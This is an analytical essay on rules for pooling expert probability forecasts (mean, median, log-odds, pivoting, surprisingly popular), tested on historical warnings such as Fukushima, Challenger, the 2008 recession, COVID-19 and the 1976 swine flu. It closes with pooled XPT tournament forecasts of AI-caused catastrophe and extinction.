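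In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated, without relying on the tree, that an earthquake like that of 1896 off Fukushima could produce a tsunami up to about 15.7 metres high at the plant. Senior managers knew the result. That summer they decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the question, and they did not build new defences in the meantime.

A timeline that TEPCO (2011) published after the accident shows that the matter was still under consideration at the start of 2011. The company had also asked the society to consider the Jogan tsunami of 869, and had surveyed the coast for sand and mud that the tsunami might have left. It found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture. TEPCO explained its studies to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami about 15 metres high flooded the plant and cut off the power that cooled its reactors.

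TEPCO's managers had some grounds for doubt. The 15.7-metre figure assumed an earthquake that nobody had recorded in that place, and specialists disagreed about whether one was possible. But waiting for them to agree required much more certainty than an action threshold does. Someone who thought the Headquarters had only a one-in-three chance of being right would still have put the risk of such an earthquake off Fukushima at about 2% over 30 years. Whether that justified action depended on the cost of protection and the damage from a flood, and more study of the trench would not have helped estimate either. The managers had the tsunami estimate and chose to wait, so pooling had not hidden it from the people who could act on it.

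Acting on the estimate might not have prevented the accident. In June 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable. The majority reasoned that a sea wall designed for the estimated tsunami would probably have failed, because the real one came from a far larger earthquake and struck the site from more directions. One judge dissented, arguing that the state could also have required waterproofing for the buildings, which would probably have worked.

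The earthquake had a magnitude of about 9, larger than the Headquarters' 2002 assessment had anticipated. Several stretches of the trench broke together, a possibility that researchers added to their logic trees after the disaster. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers has since acknowledged that its engineers and researchers failed to estimate the scale of the disaster. Neither the mean nor the median could have corrected that error, because the experts had not included such an earthquake in the tree.

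## Four historical warnings and whether pooling buried them

Besides Fukushima, people cite the Challenger accident, the 2008 recession, the first weeks of COVID-19 and the 1976 swine flu scare as cases in which officials mishandled expert warnings. To blame pooling for any of them, one has to show that someone gave the warning as a probability, that someone combined it with other forecasts, and that a different pooling rule would have put the combined probability above a sensible threshold for action.

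### Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission on the accident, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

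Feynman also collected four estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail. NASA's managers said 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. The engines worked properly on Challenger's last flight, but pooling these estimates shows what a small panel would have forecast. The table pools the two ends of the overall range, then the four engine estimates, counting the consultant's as 1.5%.

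| Rule | Two ends of the overall range | Four engine estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 in 200 | 1 in 220 |
| Median | 1 in 200 | 1 in 580 |
| Log-odds pool | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 2,100 |

The median of two forecasts equals their mean, so in the first column only the log-odds pool differs from the other rules. Suppose NASA valued the loss of a shuttle and its crew at $3 billion. A repair that removed the whole risk would be worth up to $15 million per flight using the mean, about $1 million using the log-odds pool, and $30,000 using the managers' estimate. The choice of rule matters, but either pooled result would have justified far more spending on safety than the managers' estimate.

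The engineers were much closer. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. Before the accident, a range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. NASA officials set that record aside because the rockets had carried no crew. Feynman thought that carefully selecting and inspecting parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable.

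The managers relied instead on the shuttle's past successes, which were weak evidence. Twenty-four flights had returned safely before Challenger's last launch. Even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would return safely. Someone who initially gave the engineers' and managers' figures equal weight should have lowered the weight on the engineers' figure only to 44%. Gas had also eroded O-rings on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any erosion. Officials noted that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that erosion was a sign of a fault nobody understood, so it could easily go deeper next time.

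The most famous warning came the evening before the launch, and it was a recommendation, not a probability. With freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. NASA officials at Marshall challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers conferred in private and reversed it, although their engineers still objected. The officials who gave the final approval never learned of the original advice.

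The general estimates would not have settled that night's decision, because waiting for a warmer day would have removed only the extra risk from the cold. If a delay cost $1 million and the loss was again $3 billion, an extra risk of 1 in 3,000 was enough to justify waiting. If one engineer on a panel of ten had put that extra risk at 1% and the other nine had put it at zero, the mean would have been 1 in 1,000. Nobody asked the engineers for such an estimate, and their managers had the authority to overrule them without one.

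### The 2008 recession

Unlike NASA, economists pooled their forecasts and published the result. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters asks about 50 people each quarter how likely it is that US output will fall in that quarter and in each of the next four. As the Philadelphia Fed's *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2019) explains, the published figure is the average of their probabilities, so a high forecast always raises it somewhat.

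The recession began in December 2007. In their last survey before it, the forecasters expected the economy to grow at annual rates of 2.2% and 2.3% in the first two quarters of 2008. By February they had cut these forecasts to 0.7% and 1.3%. On average, they then put the probability of a fall in output at 47% for the first quarter and 43% for the second, according to The Bond Buyer's *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth*. Revised data show that output did fall in the first quarter.

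News coverage left out much of this doubt. Derby, in *Philadelphia Fed Survey Predicts No Recession*, reported that the February survey was not predicting a contraction. The growth forecast was indeed slightly above zero, but the same forecasters thought output was almost as likely to fall that quarter as not. Averaging had preserved this warning, but a reader who saw only the headline would have missed it. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Are We in a Recession*, the survey's probability of a fall in output in the current quarter later reached 94%, the highest on record.

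Associated Press (2007) reported in November that forecasters surveyed by the National Association for Business Economics saw a growing risk of recession and had cut their fourth-quarter growth forecast from 2.5% to 1.5%. A group figure like this doesn't show how much the forecasters disagreed. If three-fifths of a panel put the chance of a recession at 20%, a fifth at 40% and a fifth at 60%, the mean is 32%, the log-odds pool 30% and the median 20%.

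The median again hides the worried minority, but the difference matters less than it does for a rare disaster. Ten recessions had begun in the United States in the previous sixty years, and any business or government that prepares for recessions at all would take a 20% chance seriously. A precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it prevents is worth taking under all three rules.

Forecasters also saw some chance of a severe recession. The Big Picture's *Economists* (2008) quotes a Wall Street Journal survey of 52 economists whose average probability of recession rose from 23% in June 2007 to 40% in January and 49% in early February 2008. On average, they gave a 39% chance that any recession would be worse than the previous two. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly a 19% chance of such a recession. But the previous two had been mild, so this was far from predicting the collapse that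 followed.

The Federal Reserve's own policymakers were less worried. Their *Summary of Economic Projections* (2007), from the end of October, gives a central range for 2008 of 1.8% to 2.5% for growth and 4.8% to 4.9% for unemployment. Unemployment averaged 6.9% in the last quarter of 2008. The central range leaves out the three highest and three lowest projections, which is a form of trimming. But publishing every projection would not have revealed concern about a deep recession, because these were projections of the most likely outcome. A policymaker who saw a 20% chance of a deep recession could still have projected growth of 2%.

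The financial crisis was the tail risk, and the best-known warning about it never appeared in a survey. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that pay in finance rewarded managers for taking risks that earn steady profits in most years and cause enormous losses in a few, as fund managers do when they sell insurance against crashes. He also feared that banks might stop lending to one another in a crisis.

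Rajan thought the probability of a catastrophic meltdown had risen but was still small. He gave no number or date, and the regular surveys covered output over the next year or so, not the chance of a banking collapse in the next decade, so no pooling rule could have included or excluded his warning. Several prominent economists in the audience rejected his argument, and even regulators he convinced would have had to estimate the probability of a meltdown themselves.

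### COVID-19, early 2020

The early COVID-19 forecasts look most like a failure of forecasting itself. On 20 February 2020, a group of superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the World Health Organization (WHO) would report more than 200,000 cases a month later. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *It's the ignorance, stupid* adds that they saw no reason to change this forecast two weeks later. Good Judgment Open (2020), a public forecasting site, settled the same question as "More than 200,000" on 19 March.

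A 3% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.94 if the event happens, close to the worst possible. One such score doesn't prove that the group was badly calibrated, because events with a 3% chance happen about once in 33 times. The forecast was also easier to defend on 20 February than it looks now, because the WHO had counted about 76,000 cases, nearly all in China, where the outbreak was slowing.

Leaving the forecast unchanged in early March is harder to defend. On 5 March the WHO counted about 80,600 cases in China and 14,800 elsewhere, and the number outside China had more than doubled in five days. If it had kept doubling every five days while China's total stayed the same, the world would have had about 199,000 cases on 20 March. A forecaster who expected that trend to continue would have put the chance of passing 200,000 at around 50%. A lower forecast could have been reasonable, since governments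 might have slowed the spread, but hardly one as low as 3%.

Another pooling rule could have raised the figure only if some members strongly disagreed. Suppose a tenth of the group had said 60% and the rest 3%. The median would still be 3%, the log-odds pool 4.4% and the mean 8.7%. More than half the group would have had to say 90% for the mean to reach 50%. Extremizing might have mattered as much as averaging. If the organisers had applied the factor of 1.5 from the tournament method described earlier, a published 3% would have been about 9% before the adjustment.

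Even a 3% forecast justified preparing for a pandemic, such as by ordering masks and tests, if the preparations cost less than 3% of the losses they would prevent. Reading 3% as "it won't happen" was a separate mistake from the forecasters'.

The answers a form offers can also hide how bad a forecaster expects things to get. On 21 February 2020, when the WHO had reported about 2,000 deaths, Good Judgment Open opened *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus*, a question about the total on 1 June. The highest available answer was "More than 5,500". Reported deaths passed that level by 15 March, and the question closed eleven weeks early. By 1 June the WHO had counted about 371,000 deaths, 67 times that level. A forecaster who expected 6,000 deaths and one who expected 400,000 would both have put nearly all their probability on the top answer, so no pooling rule could have shown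 the difference between them.

In *Prediction Tools Can Save Lives in the COVID-19 Crisis*, Aguirre, Laughlin and Dempsey count more than 18,000 new predictions on Metaculus's COVID-19 questions from late January onwards. Even with that many predictions, an alarmed minority would have had little effect on the site's headline forecast, which is a median.

Specialists who forecast a range were better at keeping the worst outcomes in view. McAndrew and Reich (2020) surveyed experts in modelling infectious disease every week from February to May. In March and April these experts predicted 150,000 to 250,000 American deaths by the end of the year, but considered nearly a million plausible. The total was almost 379,000, well above the central range but well within the wider one. Each of the five times the survey asked about deaths by the end of the year, more than half the experts did better than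 a forecaster with no skill. A hospital planner who used only the central range would have prepared for too few patients, and planning for the high scenario as well would have avoided this with capacity to spare.

### Swine flu, 1976

In 1976 American officials acted on a risk that most of their advisers privately thought unlikely. In February, laboratories identified a new swine flu virus among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One recruit died, 13 fell ill, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 had been infected. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and few people under 50 had any immunity.

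The government's advisory committee on immunisation met on 10 March. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), the official review of the episode, found that most members had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who attended but had not yet joined the committee, thought a pandemic very likely. The members did not argue for their numbers because they regarded them as personal judgments, not scientific facts. The committee agreed only that a pandemic was possible and that manufacturers should make enough vaccine for everyone.

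The risk appeared to grow as officials passed the news up through the government. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, described widespread swine flu as "a strong possibility" in a memo to his superiors. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official replied, "Unknown." Mathews then wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

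His note also merged two separate uncertainties, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. Kilbourne himself expected a fairly mild disease. If each had a 2% chance, the chance of another 1918 was 1 in 2,500, and if each had a 20% chance, it was 1 in 25. Even the lower odds may have been high enough to matter, because a 1 in 2,500 chance of a million deaths means 400 expected deaths.

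Some committee members later gave their probabilities anonymously for a Delphi study. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) used a 10% chance of an epidemic and estimated that one could cost the country more than $6 billion without preventive measures. The vaccination programme's budget was about $137 million, so if vaccination had prevented the whole loss, the threshold for vaccinating would have been a 2.3% chance of an epidemic. The experts' estimates ranged from 2% to 20%. The mean of those two endpoints is 11% and their log-odds pool is 6.7%, so either pooling method would have supported vaccination. The choice of method would have mattered only if vaccination prevented about a third of the loss or less. At exactly a third, the threshold is 6.9%, just above the log-odds pool and well below the mean.

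Schoenbaum and colleagues favoured a narrower programme than the government adopted. At a 10% probability of an epidemic, offering the vaccine to everyone did not give the greatest net benefit. A programme for adults 25 and over was worth its cost if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. Their paper appeared on 30 September 1976, the day before the first vaccinations.

No pandemic came. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) records that the programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal form of paralysis, in vaccinated people. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies roughly 450 extra cases. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, and the next health secretary dismissed Sencer.

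The decision could have been right even though no pandemic came, since an event with a 10% chance doesn't happen nine times out of ten. Sencer and Millar still defend it because they think overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake, though they accept that starting mass vaccination on the evidence from Fort Dix deserves serious debate.

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticise officials for making two decisions at once. Manufacturers needed to know within about two weeks whether to make the vaccine, because they were about to lose their supply of fertilised eggs. Officials could have decided later whether to vaccinate. Russell Alexander, a committee member, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already rejected a stockpile, because immunity takes two weeks to develop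 and air travellers could spread the virus faster than clinics could respond.

Stockpiling would have saved little money, since the vaccine accounted for $100 million of the $134 million Sencer first requested. But it would have let officials reconsider before exposing millions of people to side effects. By 1 October, more than seven months had passed without another human outbreak, but officials who had only ever called the probability of a pandemic "unknown" had no estimate to lower in response. If they had put it at 10% in March, and assumed that a pandemic virus would have a 70% chance of causing an outbreak elsewhere by October, the absence of one would have lowered their estimate to 3.2%.

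A numerical probability might not have changed the original decision, however. Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that any probability above zero was enough, because no politician could explain to voters after a pandemic that the risk had been only 2% or 5%. Any figure based on the experts' private odds would have been far above that threshold.

### Where each warning was lost

| Warning | Stated as a probability? | Pooled at the time? | Could another pooling rule have changed the decision? |
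|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle engineers' general estimates | Yes | No | Any pool would have put the risk far above the managers' figure |
| Objection on the eve of Challenger's launch | No | No | No |
| Recession surveys, 2007–2008 | Yes | Yes, by the mean | Unlikely |
| Rajan, 2005 | No | No | No |
| Superforecasters on COVID-19 | Yes | Yes | Only if a sizeable minority strongly disagreed |
| Swine flu advisers | Only in private | Not before the decision | Only if vaccination prevented about a third of the loss or less |

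None of these cases is a clear example of a warning buried by pooling. Managers at NASA and Thiokol overruled or ignored their engineers, and TEPCO's managers put off acting on their tsunami estimate. Rajan's warning included no number to pool. Averaging preserved the recession forecasts well enough, but the headlines weakened them. COVID-19 is the only case in which pooling may have buried a warning, and the slow reaction to the spread outside China is the simpler explanation there.

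Pooling would probably have helped in two of the cases. An equal-weighted mean would have put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 200, five hundred times what NASA's leaders estimated. In 1976, it would have replaced "unknown" and Mathews's certainty with a figure of about 10%, which officials could have revised as months passed without an outbreak.

Four famous episodes can't show how rare buried warnings are. People remember the Challenger engineers' warning because a public inquiry revealed their names and arguments, but a warning hidden by a committee's published median may never become known outside the committee.

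## Pooling methods designed to find informed minorities

When nine forecasters say 0.1% and one says 20%, readers can't tell from the numbers alone whether the dissenter has found real evidence or made a mistake. In several pooling methods, each forecaster therefore also predicts what the others will say. Forecasters with evidence that few others have seen usually expect to be outnumbered, while those who rely on common knowledge tend to expect agreement.

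### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) illustrates the idea with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, probably because they know it is a large, historic city in the state. A minority know the capital is Harrisburg. The two groups are about equally confident, so giving confident people more weight doesn't change the result.

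The "surprisingly popular" rule works in three steps:

1. Each person answers yes or no and predicts what percentage of people will answer yes.
2. The organiser averages the predictions.
3. If the yes vote is larger than the average prediction, the rule selects yes. If it is smaller, the rule selects no.

People who answer yes about Philadelphia expect almost everyone to agree with them, and people who answer no expect to be in the minority. Both groups therefore predict a large yes vote. The actual yes vote is smaller than predicted, so the rule selects no, which is correct. When the question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, the yes vote is larger than predicted, so the rule selects yes, the majority's answer, which is also correct.

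Prelec and colleagues also constructed an idealised version of both questions, in which everyone reasons perfectly from the evidence they have.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes vote predicted by those who answer yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes vote predicted by those who answer no | 71% | 25% |
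| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular (and correct) answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have the same votes and confidence levels but different correct answers, so a rule that used only those figures would get one of the questions wrong.

### What the theorem assumes

The rule works because an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false. Suppose 60% of people vote yes when the right answer is no, and 90% vote yes when the right answer is yes. People who know both figures but not the answer will predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. If the right answer is no, the actual yes vote is 60%, which is below the average prediction.

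Prelec and colleagues prove that people will always underestimate the vote for the correct answer, unless everyone votes for it. Their theorem for yes-or-no questions assumes that:

- everyone starts with the same probability for each answer;
- everyone knows how common each kind of evidence would be if either answer were true;
- people's evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed;
- everyone applies Bayes' rule correctly and votes by the same cutoff;
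- the crowd is infinitely large.

The cutoff doesn't have to be 50%, so each member could vote yes if they put the risk of a disaster above 1%. On the panel of ten, the dissenter would cast the only yes vote, 10% of the total. If the other nine predict a yes vote of 2% and the dissenter predicts 10%, the average prediction is 2.8%, and the rule selects yes because the actual share is higher. But in a group this small, a lone yes vote wins whenever the average prediction is below 10%, so a careless member's vote could decide the result as easily as an informed member's.

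### Error reductions

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices, in studies with 20 to 51 participants each. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. The reduction in errors was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge.

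The art study is the closest to forecasting a rare disaster, because people who price an unfamiliar work may assume that expensive works are rare. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had about a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Everyone's price reflected the same belief about rarity, so the vote counted that belief once per person. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting a high price once about 25% of the panel voted for it.

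### Pivoting and peer-prediction weights

The surprisingly popular rule selects an answer but doesn't produce a probability. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) introduces a method for numerical estimates called pivoting. Each person gives their own estimate and predicts the average of everyone else's. Someone who has only shared information should give the same number for both, while private evidence should move a person's own estimate further than their prediction of the others, who haven't seen that evidence.

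If f is the average estimate and g is the average prediction, the difference f − g shows which way the private evidence points. The basic version, minimal pivoting, adds this difference to the mean:

f + (f − g).

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes adding twice the difference f − g. In theory, the best correction for a large crowd is (f − g) / (p × w), where p is the share of people with private evidence and w is the weight they give it, but the organiser rarely knows p or w. Rilling proves that, if a large crowd answers ideally, two is the largest fixed multiple of the difference that never gives a higher expected squared error than the mean.

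Other methods use the same two answers to weight individuals. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) weight each person by the gap between their own forecast and their prediction of the others' average, so a person who expects everyone to agree with them gets no weight.

Palley and Satopää (2023), in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, also calculate a separate weight for each person. Roughly, they choose the weights that make the group's combined prediction of other people's answers as accurate as possible. In an example about the Three Gorges Dam included with their software, metaggR, six estimates range from 50 to 374. The mean is 230, but the weighted estimate is 329, higher than five of the six. The two people with the highest estimates also expected to differ most from the others. The software also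 has an outlier-robust version, which could reduce a dissenter's influence on a tail-risk panel.

### Applying them to the panel of ten

The panel's results depend on what its members expect one another to say. Their own forecasts, which average 2.09%, are the same in every row of the table.

| The nine expect others to average | The dissenter expects others to average | Minimal pivoting | Neutral pivoting | Martinie and colleagues' weights |
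|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.1% | 6.1% | 20% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 4.5% | 14% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 2.1% | 2.1% | Undefined |

In the first row, the dissenter knows that nobody else is worried, and all three methods raise the pooled forecast above the mean. In the third row, all ten forecasts are the same, but the nine who are not worried wrongly assume that others are. Their average prediction is higher than the average forecast, so both pivoting formulas give negative numbers. The analyst has to replace these with zero, losing a warning that the plain mean would have preserved.

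In the last row, the dissenter wrongly expects everyone else to agree, so pivoting makes no correction. Real dissenters may make a milder version of this mistake, since the XPT participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

Pivoting also gives limited help to a lone dissenter in a large group. If 99 people forecast 0.1%, one forecasts 20%, and everyone expects the others to average 0.1%, the mean is 0.30%. Minimal pivoting raises it to 0.50% and neutral pivoting to 0.70%, but both are below the 1% threshold. Martinie and colleagues' method again gives the dissenter all the weight and produces 20%.

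### Tests of pivoting and related weights

Rilling compared the methods in 12 experiments with 46 to 165 participants each. Neutral pivoting had a lower typical error than the mean in all 12, and the lowest of any method in eight. It reduced the error by 8% to 25% on general-knowledge questions, but by only 3% and 1% on two sets of college basketball games, the only future events in the study.

Martinie and colleagues tested their weights on 500 true-or-false science statements with 459 participants. After they pushed the weighted forecasts away from 50% by a factor of 2.5, the Brier score was 0.066 better than the simple mean's and 0.034 better than that of minimal pivoting with the same adjustment. On the panel of ten, this adjustment would cut the 20% in the first row of the table to 3.0% and the 14% in the second row to 1.1%.

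None of these studies reports results for events with a probability below 5%. Half of the science statements were true, for example. Some of Palley and Soll's experiments provide indirect evidence. Participants estimated how often biased coins would land heads, and minimal pivoting helped most when the true probability was near 50% and less when it was near 0% or 100%. Participants' estimates had drifted towards 50%, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair.

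In a larger test of aggregation methods, *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms*, König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026) had 129 research teams submit methods for pooling forecasts in four subject areas over six months. They present the results as a challenge to the predictability of crowd forecasting, so a method's success on trivia questions is a poor reason to expect it to succeed on rare disasters.

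### Contribution weights

When a panel has answered earlier questions, an organiser can look for informed minorities without asking panellists to predict each other's answers. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measure each person's contribution by how much worse the crowd's score becomes, on average over past questions, when they remove that person. People with positive contributions get weights proportional to their contributions, and everyone else gets zero.

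Cooke's weights depend on how well each expert does alone, whereas contribution weights give more influence to people who are right when the crowd is wrong. Budescu and Chen's earlier draft, *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, gives an example in which nine people forecast 20%, a tenth person forecasts 70%, and the event happens. Including the tenth person raises the mean from 20% to 25% and improves the crowd's Brier score from 0.64 to 0.56.

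In Budescu and Chen's main test, 1,233 volunteers on a forecasting website predicted 104 current events. The researchers calculated weights for the 420 who had answered at least ten questions. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the weighted forecast scored 88.3 and the simple mean 83.7, so the weights closed 28% of the gap to a perfect score. Weighting people by their own past scores did worse than the simple mean.

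On 90 later events, contribution weights closed 39% of the remaining gap overall but did worse than the simple mean on economic questions. In Budescu and Chen's first test, they closed only 7% of the gap under a log score, which is more relevant to tail risks. The published results don't separate out rare events. *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model* (Chen, Budescu and colleagues, 2016) later tested the weights on data from a multiyear geopolitical tournament.

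Contribution weights can change abruptly on rare events. Suppose the panel of ten gives the same forecasts on 20 questions about unrelated disasters. If none of the disasters happens, removing the dissenter would have improved the crowd's score every time, so the dissenter gets no weight and the pooled forecast for the next question is 0.1%. If each disaster has a 2% chance, there is a 67% chance that none of the 20 happens.

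If one of the 20 disasters happens, the dissenter's contribution to that question outweighs the small losses on the other 19. The nine other forecasters have negative contributions because they pulled the mean down when it should have been higher. The dissenter gets all the weight, and the next pooled forecast rises from 0.1% to 20%.

Once there is a long record, the method gives dissenters far more credit for a correct warning than it takes away for a false alarm. On this panel, one correct warning offsets about 90 false alarms, so a person who keeps forecasting 20% can have a positive contribution even if only 2% of those warnings come true. For risks that won't resolve for decades, there may be no relevant record for calculating contributions.

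### Rewarding the crowd's accuracy

An organiser could also reward each forecaster for the accuracy of the crowd's mean, as Peker (2022) proposes in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*. An expert who expects others to rely on shared information then has a reason to exaggerate their own forecast to correct the mean. In Peker's coin-flipping experiments, people with private evidence did exaggerate on average.

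On the panel of ten, a dissenter who believes the risk is 20% and expects the others to say 0.1% would do best to report 100%. This would raise the mean to 10.1%, closer to the dissenter's belief, but anyone who read the individual forecasts would see a 100% forecast that nobody believes. The method also needs a known outcome to score the forecasts against.

### Informed and mistaken minorities

Methods that rely on people's predictions of each other's forecasts can't distinguish an informed minority from a mistaken one that knows it is outnumbered. The dissenter might be an engineer who has seen cracks in a dam, or someone who believes a theory that engineers rejected years ago. Both could forecast a 20% chance of failure and expect everyone else to say 0.1%, so every method in the earlier table would treat them identically. The surprisingly popular theorem excludes the second case by assuming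 that everyone interprets evidence correctly.

Suppose 100 people in a crowd of 1,000 believe a false rumour that the dam is cracked. They know that few people agree with them and predict that 10% will vote yes. The other 900 have never heard the rumour and predict 2%. The actual yes vote of 10% exceeds the average prediction of 2.8%, so the rule selects the false answer. If the 900 knew about the rumour and predicted that 12% of people would believe it, the rule would reject it. But publicity could also make the rule reject a true warning, if people overestimated how many others believed it.

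People can also manipulate the rule by deliberately predicting a low vote for the answer they want to win. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest scoring people with the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions of the vote and answers that prove more common than predicted. Unlike reciprocal scoring, it can reward someone for honestly giving an answer that most people reject.

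## AI catastrophe forecasts under different pooling rules

Real forecasts of AI catastrophe resemble those of the invented panel of ten, with many probabilities near zero and a few very high ones. The XPT collected enough forecasts to show how much the published figure depends on the pooling rule.

The organisers chose medians for their headline figures. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports separate medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

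| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A median protects the figure from careless answers, and the tournament had some. Participants later recalled colleagues who rated an event as more likely by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and one who predicted that fewer than 100 future humans would ever live.

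However, a stable median can look like agreement. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the 95% confidence intervals for extinction from any cause were narrow, with upper limits only two to five times the lower ones. Those intervals show how precisely the tournament measured the median forecast, so they would be just as narrow if the most worried tenth of forecasters had all said 90%.

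People can also mistake a median for a mean. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with one of the organisers. Karger describes the experts' 6% forecast of extinction from any cause as "averaged across all of the experts", but the announcement gives the same 6% as the median. A listener could easily assume that the highest forecasts had pulled the figure up.

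### One set of forecasts, three results

Vasco Grilo compared pooling rules using 163 individual XPT forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. They came from superforecasters, AI experts and specialists in other risks. He first converted each forecast to a constant annual risk. If p is the probability of extinction between the start of 2023 and the end of 2100, a period of 78 years, the annual risk is

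1 − (1 − p)^(1/78).

Conversely, an annual risk of *a* gives a probability of 1 − (1 − *a*)^78 by 2100. The last column of the table applies this formula to Grilo's results, which leave out seven forecasts of exactly zero.

| Rule | Annual risk | Converted to risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | 8.9% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Log-odds pool | 0.00548% | 0.43% |

The mean annual risk is 22 times the log-odds pool. Converting annual risks to a probability by 2100 is reliable for the median and nearly so for the log-odds pool, but it overstates the mean. For example, if two people forecast 92% and 0% by 2100, their mean forecast is 46%, but averaging their annual risks and converting back gives 71%. Because no forecast in the tournament was above about 92%, the true mean by 2100 must lie between 3.5% and 8.9%, which is still roughly eight to 21 times the log-odds pool.

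The individual forecasts varied far more than the results of the different pooling rules. The lowest nonzero forecast was about 1 in 100 billion by 2100. Without the zeros and the most extreme 5% at each end, the forecasts ranged from about 1 in a million to 37%.

If the action threshold were 2%, only the mean would be high enough to justify protection. About one forecaster in 20 put the risk at 37% or more, and publishing just the median or the log-odds pool would hide their warning.

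Extinction would be so bad that some precautions are justified even at very low probabilities, so a low median forecast need not lead to inaction. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several risks. The only exception in these surveys was when superforecasters allocated $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on catastrophic risks. In the survey after the tournament, they gave nuclear risk the most and AI the second most.

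### The seven zeros

Six of the seven people who forecast exactly zero were superforecasters. Grilo left out the zeros because nobody can be infinitely confident that AI won't cause extinction, and he supposed these forecasters meant an extremely small number.

Restoring the seven zero forecasts would lower the annual mean only from 0.120% to 0.115%, but it would reduce the log-odds pool to zero. An analyst could instead replace the zeros with a tiny probability, but the result depends on the probability chosen. Replacing all seven with 1 in a million by 2100 lowers the log-odds pool from 0.43% to about 0.30%. Replacing them with 1 in 100 billion, the lowest nonzero forecast, lowers it to about 0.18%.

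Leaving out the zeros avoids this arbitrary choice, but it removes seven of the least worried people, who did express a view, and so raises every pooled figure slightly.

### Why a higher mean isn't evidence of danger

The mean is higher than the other results only because it gives large probabilities more influence. If the person who said 92% had said 99%, the mean would have risen even if no one had learned anything new about AI. So neither the higher mean nor the low log-odds pool is evidence about whether the most worried forecasters or those near zero are right.

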